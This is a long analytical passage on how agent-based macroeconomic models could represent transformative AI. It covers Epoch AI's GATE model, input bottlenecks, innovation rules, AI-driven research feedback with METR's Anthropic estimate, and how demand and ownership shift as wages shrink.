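### GATE: from investment to automation and back

The growth formula assumes full automation. In the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous (GATE) model, built by the research organisation Epoch AI, investment causes automation. *GATE* (2025) describes a loop with four steps.

First, investment buys compute. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary machines, AI chips, and research into better chips and software. Chips cost more when the planner buys them quickly. With the default settings, buying chips equal to a tenth of the existing stock in a year costs about a third more per chip than the base price. Buying half the stock costs nearly four times the base price per chip, and buying the whole stock again costs ten times. Since 30 per cent of chips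 wear out each year, even keeping the stock constant costs 2.3 times the base price per chip.

Second, the planner uses some compute to train AI, which raises the share of tasks AI can do from an initial 10 per cent. Above a threshold, each tenfold increase in training compute automates the same additional share of tasks. By default, full automation needs about 60 billion times the compute of the largest training run at the start of 2025, counting better software as extra compute. Epoch AI considers this figure highly uncertain and lets users vary it by a factor of 100 million.

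Third, the rest of the compute runs the trained AI as "digital workers", which join people in producing output. Tasks that AI can't yet do limit the gains from those it can, because the elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, the same as Wossnig's. Finally, the extra output pays for more chips, which restarts the loop.

According to Potlogea and Ho's *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025), growth can exceed 20 per cent a year when AI has automated only 30 per cent of tasks. Their default simulation has the world economy growing by 23 per cent in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely. It also puts optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, nearly a quarter of world output. They then added three factors that slow growth: AI developers capture only part of the benefits of their research, investors don't know how far automation can go, and workers can't switch tasks. With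 all three, growth was still 12 per cent once AI could do 40 per cent of tasks.

Potlogea and Ho infer that a large acceleration is easier to produce than they had thought, and that the world may be investing too little in AI. The first conclusion has some support, since the acceleration occurred despite all three brakes. The second has less, because the gap between $25 trillion and actual spending might mean that investors are too cautious, but might equally mean, as Potlogea and Ho acknowledge, that the model leaves out something investors can see. Epoch AI itself advises using GATE for broad patterns and not for its numbers.

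### What separate firms and households would add

Part of the gap could come from the planner, who maximises the well-being of a single representative household and can invest any share of output without anyone's agreement. Epoch AI estimates that the world actually saves about 27 per cent of its output. At that rate, the machine-growth formula gives 4 per cent growth if depreciation is 5 per cent, and a shrinking economy if depreciation is 18 per cent. GATE also has no prices, wages or interest rates, so nobody in it can misread the market, run out of credit or go bankrupt.

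In an agent-based version, AI companies would have to raise the $25 trillion from profits, loans or new shareholders. Chip makers would get a surge of orders but have only their existing factories to fill them. A new chip plant takes 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, so each chip maker would have to guess whether the boom would last that long. If they all expected it to, too many plants might open just as orders fell. GATE replaces all this with a rising cost of chips, which can't produce a shortage followed by a glut.

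In GATE, the planner gives up output to expand quickly, and no one receives that output. In a stock-flow consistent model, at least part of the higher price of rapid expansion would become profit for chip makers, who could spend it, save it or build more plants with it. GATE's users can assume either that workers displaced by automation move at once to tasks that AI can't do or that they never work again. An agent-based labour market could also represent workers who search for months and may end up in worse jobs.

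GATE's formula linking compute to automation could replace the fixed timetable in Wossnig's model, so that a fall in profits or a shortage of chips would delay automation. The combined model would still need care near full automation, because in GATE training has no further use once AI can do every human task. A more capable AI might still do valuable work that no person can.

Epoch AI also leaves out the data AI systems learn from. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a growth model in which data and capital extend automation together. Either one alone gives finite growth, but together they can make output infinite within a finite time. No real economy can produce infinite output, so a simulation that behaves this way needs some physical limit.

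### Energy, land, materials and chip plants

GATE allows for an input that nobody can make more of, such as land, but by default its share of income is zero. Users can raise that share to 30 per cent. In the formula for a fully automated economy, a fixed input with income share m makes output per machine fall as machines multiply:

output = c × K^(1−m) × F^m

F is the fixed input and c is a constant. Growth now slows, and it stops when replacing old machines takes up all investment. The table shows how many times larger the stock of machines can become before growth stops, if the economy starts with q at one third and invests 60 per cent of its output.

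| Income share of the fixed input | 5% depreciation | 18% depreciation |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | No limit |
| 10% | About 1,000,000 times | 2.9 times |
| 30% | About 100 times | 1.4 times |

A scarce input could end the expansion almost at once if depreciation is fast, but could leave room for an economy far larger than today's if it is slow. The formula also assumes that machines can partly make up for a shortage, for example by building upwards when land runs out. If every machine needed a fixed amount of land or metal, growth would stop once the supply ran out.

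Electricity seems unlikely to stop the expansion of AI training before 2030. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* projects that the largest training runs will need 4 to 16 gigawatts by then, and that American plans are sufficient for runs of about 10. It also projects that leading companies will get enough chips, partly by acquiring a larger share of the world's supply. A whole economy can't get more chips this way, because one company's larger share leaves fewer for everyone else, so a macroeconomic model has to count the total supply.

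The supply of chips is hard to increase. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites an OECD finding that making semiconductors can take more than a thousand steps and, for some chips, up to 500 specialised chemicals. Only a few companies lead the supply of chip-making equipment. A self-reproducing economy would therefore need robots that could make the chemicals, silicon wafers and chip-making equipment as well as assemble other robots. Otherwise, it would have to buy these inputs from firms that still depended on people.

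Mining may adjust even more slowly. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) cites an International Energy Agency projection that copper demand will rise from 28 million tonnes in 2025 to 42 million in 2040, just under 3 per cent a year. An economy growing by 15 per cent a year would be eight times as large after fifteen years. If it used as much copper per unit of output as today, it would need about 230 million tonnes a year. It could use other metals instead, but *Photons = Tokens* points out that substitution takes time and capital and requires a physical alternative.

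Services that only people can provide limit growth if other production depends on them. If the law requires human inspectors to approve each new power station, a shortage of inspectors could stop a robot factory, whereas a shortage of live musicians would not. An agent-based model should record which firms need each service as well as how many people can provide it.

### Why fixed recipes fail

Models built from national accounts often use a table from a past year to set how much of each product an industry needs per unit of output. These input-output coefficients work well enough for a short forecast in a stable economy, but rapid automation can make them wrong in two opposite ways.

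A law firm that spends 1% of the value of its output on electricity and computing might spend 20% if AI took over most of its work. A model with fixed coefficients would keep the figure at 1% and leave out the resulting demand for chips and power. Fixed coefficients can also exaggerate a shortage. If copper ran short, power line construction would stop in the model even where builders could use aluminium.

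*The AI Industrial Explosion* partly avoids this problem by letting output shift towards the industries that make machines. But it keeps current production methods, so its result indicates how fast production could grow with today's methods if machines did the work. A modeller could also give each firm several methods that use different amounts of human labour, AI labour, electricity and metal. The firm would choose the cheapest at current prices but need months or years to switch. Shortages would then raise prices and push firms towards other methods, and firms would lose more output the longer they took to switch.

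### Growth that follows compute

Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) presents a theory of work after AI can do everything, with compute as the scarce input. Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or maintaining infrastructure, must keep expanding for the economy to grow without limit. Accessory work, which may include crafts and fine dining, doesn't have to expand for that growth to continue. As compute becomes abundant, AI takes over at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, but some accessory work may still be done only by people.

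Output then approaches a simple sum. If all work is bottleneck work, it is:

output = A × (Q + compute needed to replace all workers)

Q is the economy's compute and A is the output of one unit of compute. A worker who saves two units of compute adds 2 × A to output and earns that amount. With 100 such workers and 1,000 units of compute, labour gets 200 out of every 1,200 of income, or 17 per cent. Output grows at the rate of compute, but wages stop growing. If compute grows tenfold, labour's share falls to 2 per cent. People who do only accessory work earn less than it would cost to replace them, because there are already too many of them for automating their work to be worthwhile.

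Even if wages stagnate, Restrepo shows that total wages end up at least as high as before AI, because people could always set up a separate economy without it and earn what they used to. He notes that this argument can fail if AI uses a finite resource that people also need. A model without land or energy would therefore leave out the conditions under which wages might fall below their old level.

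Restrepo's figures also allow a rough estimate of how long the change might take. He puts the capacity of a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that of all the world's computers at 10^21, based on a 2023 estimate. If replacing a worker took as much compute as a brain, replacing the world's 3.6 billion workers would take at least 36,000 times the capacity of all those computers. Labour's share would still be about half when compute reached that level. Reaching it would take about 75 years if compute grew by 15 per cent a year, but only 15 years if it doubled annually. Faster chips would shorten both periods.

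Restrepo assumes that compute grows and doesn't explain who builds it or pays for it. An agent-based model would have to supply both.

### When automation can pay for itself

Someone has to finance all these machines, and today's workers provide some of the savings. If automation cuts their income, it may also cut the funds for further automation. Edhan and Hellman define "breakaway" as the point at which the savings of machine owners and AI owners alone can keep automation going:

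saving from capital income + saving from AI income ≥ cost of continuing automation

The cost includes replacing worn-out machines and AI, maintaining the AI that helps human workers, and automating more tasks. With q at one third, replacing machines takes 15 per cent of output if depreciation is 5 per cent, and 54 per cent if it is 18 per cent. Fast-ageing hardware can therefore prevent breakaway even when AI does most of the work. An economy can also reach breakaway while many tasks still need people.

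In a hypothetical economy with an output of 100, workers earn 40 and owners earn 60. Owners save half their income, or 30, but continuing automation costs 32, so the economy relies on workers' savings for the other 2. Further automation then lowers output to 98 but raises owners' income to 65. If the cost is still 32, owners' savings of 32.5 now cover it. The economy has reached breakaway even though output has fallen, and workers' income has dropped from 40 to 33. Edhan and Hellman prove that this can happen whenever the shift in income towards AI owners outweighs both the lost output and the rising cost of automating more tasks.

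That cost can rise steeply. In Edhan and Hellman's main example, raising the automation share by one percentage point takes ten times as much investment at 99 per cent automation as at 90 per cent. Breakaway may therefore be temporary, unless automation slows down or owners' savings grow fast enough. Edhan and Hellman also find that investors who look ahead may start relying less on workers' savings while those savings are still useful, because they expect the savings to dry up.

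The condition can't be used unchanged in most agent-based models, because banks in those models create new deposits when they lend. A firm could borrow to buy robots even if nobody had saved the money first. The extra spending would raise output, income and savings if the economy had idle factories, but would mostly raise prices if chip plants and power stations were already at full capacity. Bank lending could therefore sustain automation for some time before breakaway, until banks ran short of capital or stopped trusting that the robots would earn enough to repay the loans.

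## Innovation rules and AI that does research

Machines that build more machines can make an economy grow quickly even if nobody improves their design. Growth could be much faster if AI also did the research that improves the machines. To represent this, an agent-based model needs a rule for how firms make discoveries. The Keynes-plus-Schumpeter family has a well-developed rule, but it assumes that all researchers are people and limits how much a discovery can improve a machine.

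### The published innovation rule

Dosi and colleagues give the equations in full in their model of an economy with many industries. Only the firms that make machines do research. Each spends 4 per cent of its previous period's sales on research staff:

researchers = 0.04 × last period's sales / wage

A firm with sales of 5 million and a wage of 50,000 therefore employs four researchers. Half of them look for new designs, and the other half try to copy competitors. The chance that the first group finds something is:

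chance of a discovery = 1 − e^(−0.1 × N)

N is a scaled measure of the staff looking for new designs. The chance is about 10 per cent when N is 1, 63 per cent when N is 10, and almost 100 per cent when N is 100. A discovery then changes the machine's productivity at random:

new A = old A × (1 + x)

A is what a worker can produce with the machine, and x is a random draw between −0.15 and 0.15, most likely near zero. The firm makes a separate draw for the productivity of the workers who build the machine. Many new designs are worse than the old one, so the firm compares the new and old designs and sells the one with the lowest sum of the machine's price and nine times the labour cost of making one unit with it.

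These equations rule out very fast progress, whatever else happens in the simulated economy. Suppose a firm has so many researchers that it makes a discovery every period, and it keeps only those that improve A. Its machines then improve by an average of 2.3 per cent per period. A single discovery can add at most 15 per cent, however many researchers the firm hires. If a period is a quarter, four improvements of that size in a row would raise productivity by 75 per cent in a year. That would be fast for machine tools, but Korinek estimates that effective compute for AI training has been growing tenfold a year.

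Research effort also stays roughly constant as the economy grows. If productivity and wages both double, the firm in the example has sales of 10 million, pays each researcher 100,000 and still employs four. With no workers, N is zero and discoveries stop. The rule therefore fails the limit test in the same way as CrashLab's production function.

### New products that need more workers

Dosi and colleagues built their model to study whether new products can replace the jobs that better machines destroy. In each period, scientific progress has a 3 per cent chance of making a new technological paradigm possible. A paradigm is a new generation of machines, as electric motors were after steam engines, and starts out up to 10 per cent more productive than the best existing machines. Machine makers' own research only affects whether they gain access to a paradigm, so more research spending can't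 make the next one arrive sooner.

Once a machine maker has adopted a new paradigm, a new luxury industry may appear that uses its machines. The products of new industries are more complex, meaning that they take more stages to make, and every stage needs both workers and machines:

workers per unit of output = number of stages / output per worker at each stage

If better machines double output per worker while the economy shifts to goods with twice as many production stages, each unit takes as many workers as before. Demand contributes to this shift because households spend up to roughly the median income on basic goods and save the rest for luxuries.

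Across 100 simulations, the economy grew by an average of 2.6 per cent per period, and unemployment averaged 7 per cent. Dosi and colleagues conclude that the model "never reaches stages of full technological unemployment", but their table of results lists a maximum unemployment rate of 55 per cent. That figure appears to be the average for one whole simulation. If so, more than half the workforce was unemployed on average in that simulation, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that no deep technological unemployment occurred.

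The good average result depends partly on how the model sets product complexity. A new product always has at least as many stages as the average product of its kind, and a new luxury has about two-thirds more on average. Complexity also rises slowly, because a new paradigm arrives about every 33 periods and can produce at most one luxury industry. A tenfold rise would take roughly 150 periods, even if each new luxury immediately replaced all the older ones. If AI raised output per worker tenfold within ten periods, new products would come far too late to keep everyone in work. If AI could also do the extra stages, those stages would create demand for chips and robots rather than for workers.

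The labour market matters just as much. Dosi and colleagues assume a "Fordist" regime modelled on rich Western countries between the Second World War and the late 1970s. Wages rise fully in line with productivity and barely respond to unemployment, and firms dismiss workers only when making losses. Workers can therefore afford the new products. Dosi and colleagues warn against easily generalising the results to other regimes, including today's. They leave to future research the case of simpler products and a different labour market, which might produce a jobless economy. Their model is good evidence that new products can maintain employment when wages follow productivity and the products need human labour, but near-total automation would remove both conditions.

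### The condition for research feedback

To represent AI researchers, a model has to let research effort grow as technology improves. Many growth models use a formula of this kind:

increase in A per year = c × A^(1−β) × S^λ

A is now the level of technology in general, S is research effort and c is a constant. β measures how much harder discoveries become as technology advances. λ measures how much extra research helps, and is below one if researchers duplicate one another's work. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

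growth rate = c × S^λ / A^β

If the number of human researchers is fixed, growth slows as A rises. But suppose that AI does the research and A measures how efficiently its software uses chips. Doubling A then lets the same chips do the work of twice as many researchers, so S rises in proportion to A. Replacing S with A gives:

growth rate = c × A^(λ−β)

This formula describes research feedback. If λ is greater than β, each improvement speeds up the next. If λ equals β, growth is steady. If λ is less than β, growth slows even though AI does all the research.

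Trammell and Korinek review estimates of λ divided by β for different kinds of research. The ratio determines whether growth accelerates but not by how much, so the table also assumes that λ is 0.6. The table shows the growth rate as a multiple of its starting value.

| Type of research | λ / β | When A is 10 times higher | When A is 100 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 1/3 | 0.06 | 0.004 |
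| Whole economy, adjusted for falling average ability of researchers | 3/5 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Borderline case | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Semiconductors | 5 | 3 | 9 |

The semiconductor estimate is probably too high because it assumes that chip makers gained nothing from discoveries in other industries. For AI software, Trammell and Korinek report a ratio above one. The computation needed for many AI capabilities has roughly halved each year, while the number of AI researchers has grown somewhat more slowly.

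The Keynes-plus-Schumpeter rule resembles a special case where β is zero, because a 5 per cent improvement is as easy to find in an advanced economy as in a less advanced one. Trammell and Korinek discuss growth models of this type, in which more research raises growth only up to a ceiling. Adding AI researchers to the published rule would therefore move growth towards its ceiling, where it would stay. If a modeller removed the ceiling but kept β at zero, growth would accelerate for any positive λ. Either outcome would result from how the modeller wrote the rule, so a rebuilt rule needs an explicit value for β as well as a higher ceiling.

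### Automating production, research or both

If production is fully automated, output can grow quickly by adding machines, even without better technology. Trammell and Korinek show that if technology also improves at a steady rate, the growth rate keeps rising. Limited natural resources would slow this down, but payments for them currently make up less than 5 per cent of income, so Trammell and Korinek expect that growth could still be much faster than today's.

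The effect of automating research alone is less certain. Production still needs workers, so the economy can supply more machines for research only as technology improves. With the whole-economy ratio of one third, those extra machines are too few to keep growth accelerating. If the population grows by 1 per cent a year, automating research raises long-run growth in output per person only from 0.33 to 0.5 per cent a year.

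It could still cause a large temporary burst of progress. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. They assume that a brain performs 10^15 operations per second. With Restrepo's range of 10^16 to 10^18, the same chips could run between 10,000 and 1 million. But the total capacity of these chips has doubled about every ten months, and if that continued, even the lowest figure would pass 10 million in a little over eight years. A temporary burst could have permanent effects if it led to machines that could automate production.

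When AI does the research and capital also contributes to production, the condition for accelerating growth becomes easier to meet:

λ / β > 1 − α

Here α measures how strongly output responds to extra capital. Better technology raises output, some of that output becomes new machines, and the machines raise output again. If α is one third, as is common in models of today's economy, the ratio must exceed two-thirds, and the adjusted estimate of 3/5 is just below that. If machines do all the work and natural resources earn 5 per cent of income, α is 0.95 and the ratio only has to exceed 0.05. Even the lowest estimate in the table is well above that. A model could therefore miss most of the acceleration if it automates factories but keeps a fixed innovation rule, or if it automates research but still needs people in its factories.

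### Evidence that the loop has begun

The best public evidence on whether AI speeds up its own development comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

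The estimate is uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on the main capability index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

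AI's contribution to the pace of AI progress seems to be recent. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes an earlier Anthropic statement about a jump in capability with its Mythos Preview model. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. METR likewise thinks that factors other than AI's contribution probably played a larger role in the acceleration of late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links an earlier acceleration to the reasoning models that appeared in 2024. A modeller therefore can't assume that every increase in the pace of AI progress comes from AI speeding up research.

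The METR finding also doesn't show whether λ is greater than β. In the growth formula with λ at 0.6, roughly tripling research effort doubles the pace of progress, regardless of β. The value of β matters later, when the next improvements turn out to be easier or harder to find. METR's estimate does support including AI in the research effort of a model that starts in 2026.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders had typically estimated. AI could therefore keep improving for a while even if chip factories fell behind, which is a reason to separate AI research from the supply of chips. But Kaplan also describes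 compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which is the basis of a serious objection to the idea of runaway progress.

### What could slow the loop

AI researchers need compute for experiments as well as for thinking. Suppose that research effort combines the two in this way:

S = T^a × E^(1−a)

T is the amount of thinking, E is the number of experiments, and a is the weight on thinking. If better software increases T but E stays fixed, growth accelerates only if λ / β exceeds 1 / a. With equal weights, the ratio has to exceed two instead of one. The estimate for AI software may not be that high. It may also be an overestimate, because AI companies increased their computing power along with their research staff, and some of the progress came from the extra experiments this allowed.

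But better algorithms may relax the limit. If a discovery halves the compute needed to train a model of a given capability, the same chips can train twice as many such models. That helps when small experiments are informative, but much less when researchers can learn what they need only from training runs that use most of the company's chips.

Some algorithms work much better at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. Someone comparing efficiency over several years might attribute the fourfold gain to the algorithm, although it appeared only because the company bought more chips. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could not repeat that kind of progress.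 Davidson accepts the objection but thinks it has little effect on the case for feedback, because AI companies probably measure progress every few months, and scale changes little in that time. This is a guess about company practice, and he asks the companies to publish the data needed to check it.

Research work that AI does not yet speed up may be another bottleneck. METR's Thomas Kwa has modelled how such work limits the gains from faster coding. If researchers spend half their time coding and every project needs the same mix of coding and other work, even instant coding can at most double their output. Kwa notes that some colleagues at METR disagree with his analysis. The limit on output would weaken as AI learned to choose experiments and interpret results. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but a macroeconomic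 simulation may cover decades.

Trammell and Korinek raise two objections that depend on the rest of the economy. Research may need information that only real economic activity can generate, such as how a new machine performs in thousands of factories, in which case virtual researchers would eventually have to wait for output to grow. Very fast progress could also discourage investment, because each innovator earns profits only until someone develops something better. If that happened within weeks, few firms would pay for expensive research. Agent-based models are well suited to representing the second problem, but the published innovation rule leaves it out because firms spend 4 per cent of their sales on research even if their discoveries never earn back the cost.

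### Rebuilding the innovation rule

A rebuilt rule should treat AI capability as a variable of its own, separate from the productivity of ordinary machines. A better AI model can do more research at once, but a copper mine may not become more productive until it has new equipment. With Q for AI capability, research effort could be:

S = (human researchers + Q × compute for thinking)^a × (compute for experiments)^(1−a)

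S stays positive without human researchers as long as firms buy compute, so the rule passes the limit test. AI developers would buy that compute at the market price from a limited supply, so a shortage of chips would slow research, and a boom in AI services could take compute away from research. GATE's planner also divides compute between uses, but in an agent-based model competing firms could bid up the price of compute or run out of money.

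The published formula for the chance of a discovery needs surprisingly little change. If discoveries arrive at random, at an average of 0.1 × N per period, then 1 − e^(−0.1 × N) is exactly the chance of at least one. The published rule ignores any others that the firm makes in the same period. A modeller can count them all and let their average number depend on the feedback formula:

average discoveries per period = c × S^λ / Q^β

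Each discovery would still multiply Q by a modest random factor, but a hundred successive draws from the published range, with the firm keeping only the improvements, would raise productivity about tenfold. At historical levels of research, the change would make little difference. About 26 per cent of machine makers innovate in an average period of Dosi and colleagues' simulations, which corresponds to roughly 0.3 discoveries per machine maker if the model counts them all.

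No one can yet estimate λ, β and a precisely for AI that does most of its own research, so modellers should run the simulation with values on both sides of the threshold. They can use some company data to set Q's starting point and recent growth. Kaplan has published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, and OpenAI has published a similar record. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before later training teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. It is a useful measure of progress in pretraining, but a modeller would need other tests to capture improvements from later training.

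The model also needs rules for how discoveries spread. In the published model, customers benefit from a better design only when they buy a new machine, and a machine can last 19 periods. An AI developer can update software that already runs on its customers' chips, so all its customers might benefit in the same period. Competing developers could copy the discovery later, at some cost. The original developer would have little time to recover its spending if they copied quickly, but could gain a long lead if they copied slowly. Research budgets should therefore depend on the profits developers expect, instead of being a fixed share of sales.

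Finally, the rule should not have an arbitrary ceiling like CrashLab's tenfold limit on productivity. If λ is well above β, growth that starts at 10 per cent a year can become infinite in about two decades, as it would with the semiconductor values in the table. A cap would prevent this, but users could not learn from it why growth stopped. If the model included shortages of chips, experiments or data, growth would slow for a reason that users could examine, and some firms could profit by relieving the shortages.

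These changes would also alter who gets paid for research. In the published model, firms spend their research budgets on wages, which workers use to buy goods. If firms spend the same budgets on compute, the money goes first to the companies that own the chips, and demand then depends on what those companies and their shareholders do with it.

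## Income, spending and ownership when wages shrink

Automation could redirect income from workers to the owners of machines and chips. Research budgets are a small part of that income. Wages are a much larger part, and households spend most of what they earn. Whether an automated economy can sell its output therefore depends on what the owners do with the money. Modellers often decide this when they choose a closure, before they run any simulation.

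### From layoffs to lost sales

*The AI Layoff Trap* analyses how one firm's saving on wages becomes a loss of sales for others. Suppose ten firms of equal size share a market, and one of them replaces workers who earned 100 in total with AI that costs 60. Those workers spent 85 of their wages evenly across the ten firms. If nothing replaces their income, each firm loses 8.5 in sales. The firm that automated has saved 40, so it is still at least 31.5 better off. If all ten firms do the same, each saves 40 but loses 85 in sales.

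Each firm profits from automating whatever the others do, so a voluntary agreement to keep staff would not hold. A tax on capital income would not change the decision, because it takes the same fraction of profit with or without automation. *The AI Layoff Trap* instead proposes a tax on each automated task, equal to the sales that other firms lose as a result. In the example, the tax is 76.5, well above the 40 that the firm saves by automating. The revenue could pay for retraining, and the tax could shrink as more of the dismissed workers found new income.

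In an agent-based model, hiring rules carry these losses from one period to the next, including at firms that do not sell to households. *Automated and Distributed Statistical Analysis of Economic Agent-Based Models* (2021) explains that machine makers in the benchmark model by Caiani and colleagues also hire in proportion to planned output, so they cut jobs when orders fall. How far this spiral goes depends on spending that does not come from wages.

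### One shock under two closures

Take an economy with an output of 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. Workers spend 0.85 of their income and owners 0.35, the values in Wossnig's model. Consumption is then 65, and the other 35 is mostly investment. For any labour share s:

output = other spending / (1 − 0.85 × s − 0.35 × (1 − s))

Now automation cuts the labour share from 0.60 to 0.05. Out of an income of 100, households would consume only 37.5. If other spending stays at 35, firms sell 72.5 and cut production to match. Incomes fall, so sales drop to 62.2 in the next round, then to 58.3, and eventually settle at 56. Sales stop falling there because household income is low enough that saving is only 35, equal to other spending.

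The modeller could instead assume that output stays at capacity. Other spending then has to rise from 35 to 62.5 per cent of output to offset the whole fall in consumption.

| | Before automation | Other spending fixed | Output at capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 56 | 100 |
| Wages | 60 | 2.8 | 5 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 53.2 | 95 |
| Consumption | 65 | 21 | 37.5 |
| Other spending | 35 | 35 | 62.5 |

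Technology, the labour share and spending habits are the same in the last two columns, so the closure alone causes the collapse. Owners gain even in the slump, but they would gain far more without it.

Neither closure is very realistic. Firms that can't sell their goods have little reason to keep ordering machines. If 20 of the original 35 of investment shrinks in proportion to output and only 15 is fixed, output falls to 35 instead of 56, and owners end up poorer than they started. The capacity closure requires an investment share of 62.5 per cent, which is far above what the world saves today, though a fully automated economy could use it. In the earlier example of machines that build machines, with 5 per cent depreciation, that share would give growth of about 16 per cent a year. The closure assumes that owners want such a boom and keep paying for it.

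### Wossnig's automated economy

Wossnig uses the capacity closure. Robots work alongside the less skilled half of the workforce and AI alongside the more skilled half. The automated share of tasks rises from half to nearly all. Households spend the fractions of income given above, plus 3 per cent of the value of their shares. In the main version, a foreign company owns the AI and charges a licence fee of about 13 per cent of output.

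Automation can't cause a slump under these rules. Wossnig acknowledges this in an appendix on the model's assumptions and calls a demand-side recession "arguably the outcome the displacement literature fears most".

One result shows how much depends on the closure. Once automation is complete, machines are so plentiful that shares in domestic firms earn a slightly negative return. Households still invest their savings in machines because the model allows no other use for unspent output. Real investors could hold cash or government bonds instead. If they did, firms would have unsold goods, and the economy would start to resemble the one in the middle column of the table.

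In this economy, the labour share settles at about 0.40 if no new human tasks appear, and at about 0.60 if new tasks roughly balance automation. Cognitive workers' part of that share nearly disappears, while routine workers keep more of theirs because the low elasticity of substitution makes the remaining human tasks valuable. Even a fall to 0.40 would reduce demand enough to lower output in the earlier example to 78, if other spending stayed fixed at 35.

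In a later experiment, Wossnig converts part of the lost labour income into unemployment. A chosen fraction of displaced workers, starting with the least skilled, lose their jobs. The remaining employees share the wage bill, and the state pays the unemployed a benefit. With balanced new tasks and a moderate fraction, unemployment settles between 10 and 20 per cent. With no new tasks and a high fraction, it approaches half the workforce. Varying the fraction from 0.1 to 0.5 changes the unemployment rate by more than 20 percentage points, and Wossnig considers the fraction the model's least well-founded number. Output is the same in every case because the calculation only divides an existing wage bill differently, so the experiment can't test whether unemployment would cause more unemployment.

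### Who ends up owning the machines

The model is more informative about ownership. Its main measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient of household wealth, which is 0 when all households own the same amount and close to 1 when one household owns everything. Without taxes, the coefficient settles at about 0.63. A 1 per cent wealth tax lowers it to 0.19 and a 2 per cent wealth tax lowers it to 0.15. An income tax that funds a universal basic income lowers it only to 0.58.

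The wealth tax probably looks more effective in the model than it would be in practice. The state takes part of the tax as shares at their book value, so nobody has to sell in a hurry and prices can't fall. A government that taxes enough gradually becomes the majority owner of the economy. Wossnig therefore treats the effect as an upper limit.

Governments stay solvent if their taxes cover their spending, regardless of who owns the machines. Those that promise a basic income but levy an income tax of only 15 per cent end up with debts of about 420 times annual output. The figure is extreme because the interest rate stays at 2 per cent however much the government owes, and at that rate an unpaid debt grows more than fiftyfold in 200 periods. In practice, lenders would stop lending long before debt reached that level.

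The foreign company uses the licence fee to buy domestic shares and eventually owns about 69 per cent of the country's capital. A 15 per cent tax on income from robots lowers that share only to 64 per cent, because the tax doesn't apply to the licence fee. A 10 per cent levy on AI revenue lowers it to 51 per cent. Taxing the fee at 30 per cent and paying the proceeds to residents lowers it to 40 per cent.

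These figures also depend on what the model assumes about the AI company's fee and owners. The main version has no foreign trade, so the company can spend its fee only on the country's own assets. If it takes the whole fee home as goods, it ends up owning none of those assets, but domestic output is 25 to 30 per cent lower because less is left to invest. If the AI's owners live in the country, ownership doesn't move abroad, but the Gini coefficient is 0.60 instead of 0.54. If the AI company gains pricing power and AI takes over a larger part of production, the fee rises towards half of output and the foreign share of capital exceeds 95 per cent.

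Wossnig varied eight parameters together in about 1,150 runs to test how much the results depend on them. In a simulated economy with a wealth tax, inequality depended mainly on how much returns differ between households and how long the differences last. Tax avoidance and capital flight mattered much less, though the estimates for them were imprecise. The government's net worth depended almost entirely on the elasticity of substitution, which economists can't yet measure for a nearly automated economy. Because every run used the same rules, the analysis could not show how much the results depend on the closure.

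The model also omits bank credit, inflation, asset prices and expectations. Wossnig warns that its parameters come from an economy that automation would transform, and trusts the ranking of taxes by how well they reach the fee more than any of the amounts. The model meets only one of the three requirements for representing transformative AI, near-total automation. It treats AI as an input that the firm sector pays for, not as an economic actor, and it rules out explosive growth because the fixed timetable and low elasticity make output approach a limit.

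### When demand could collapse

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* (Imas, 2026), the economist Alex Imas examines what it would take for demand to fall as far as the fixed-spending closure implies. He imagines an island with 100 workers and 10 owners who eat fish and coconuts. Each owner wants ten fish and ten coconuts a day. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing and can't buy food. The island then consumes 200 items a day although its machines could supply 10,000, so the owners have no reason to build more machines.

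The parable holds only if owners are satiated, meaning they don't want more goods even at very low prices, and investment fails to absorb their savings. In Imas's numerical example, workers spend 0.90 of each extra unit of income and owners spend 0.20. Households also spend a basic amount of 38 whatever their income, which rises only to 40 when prices fall by 30 per cent. Even with that rise, output falls from 100 to 52 when the labour share drops from 0.60 to 0.05. Output would stay at 100 only if the basic amount roughly doubled to 76.5.

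Imas doubts that output would shrink, partly because the labour share might have to fall very far, but his own numbers give that reason little support. If basic spending rises only to 40, output is lower whenever the labour share is below 57 per cent, just three percentage points under its starting value. The case against collapse therefore has to rest on new wants, investment or policy.

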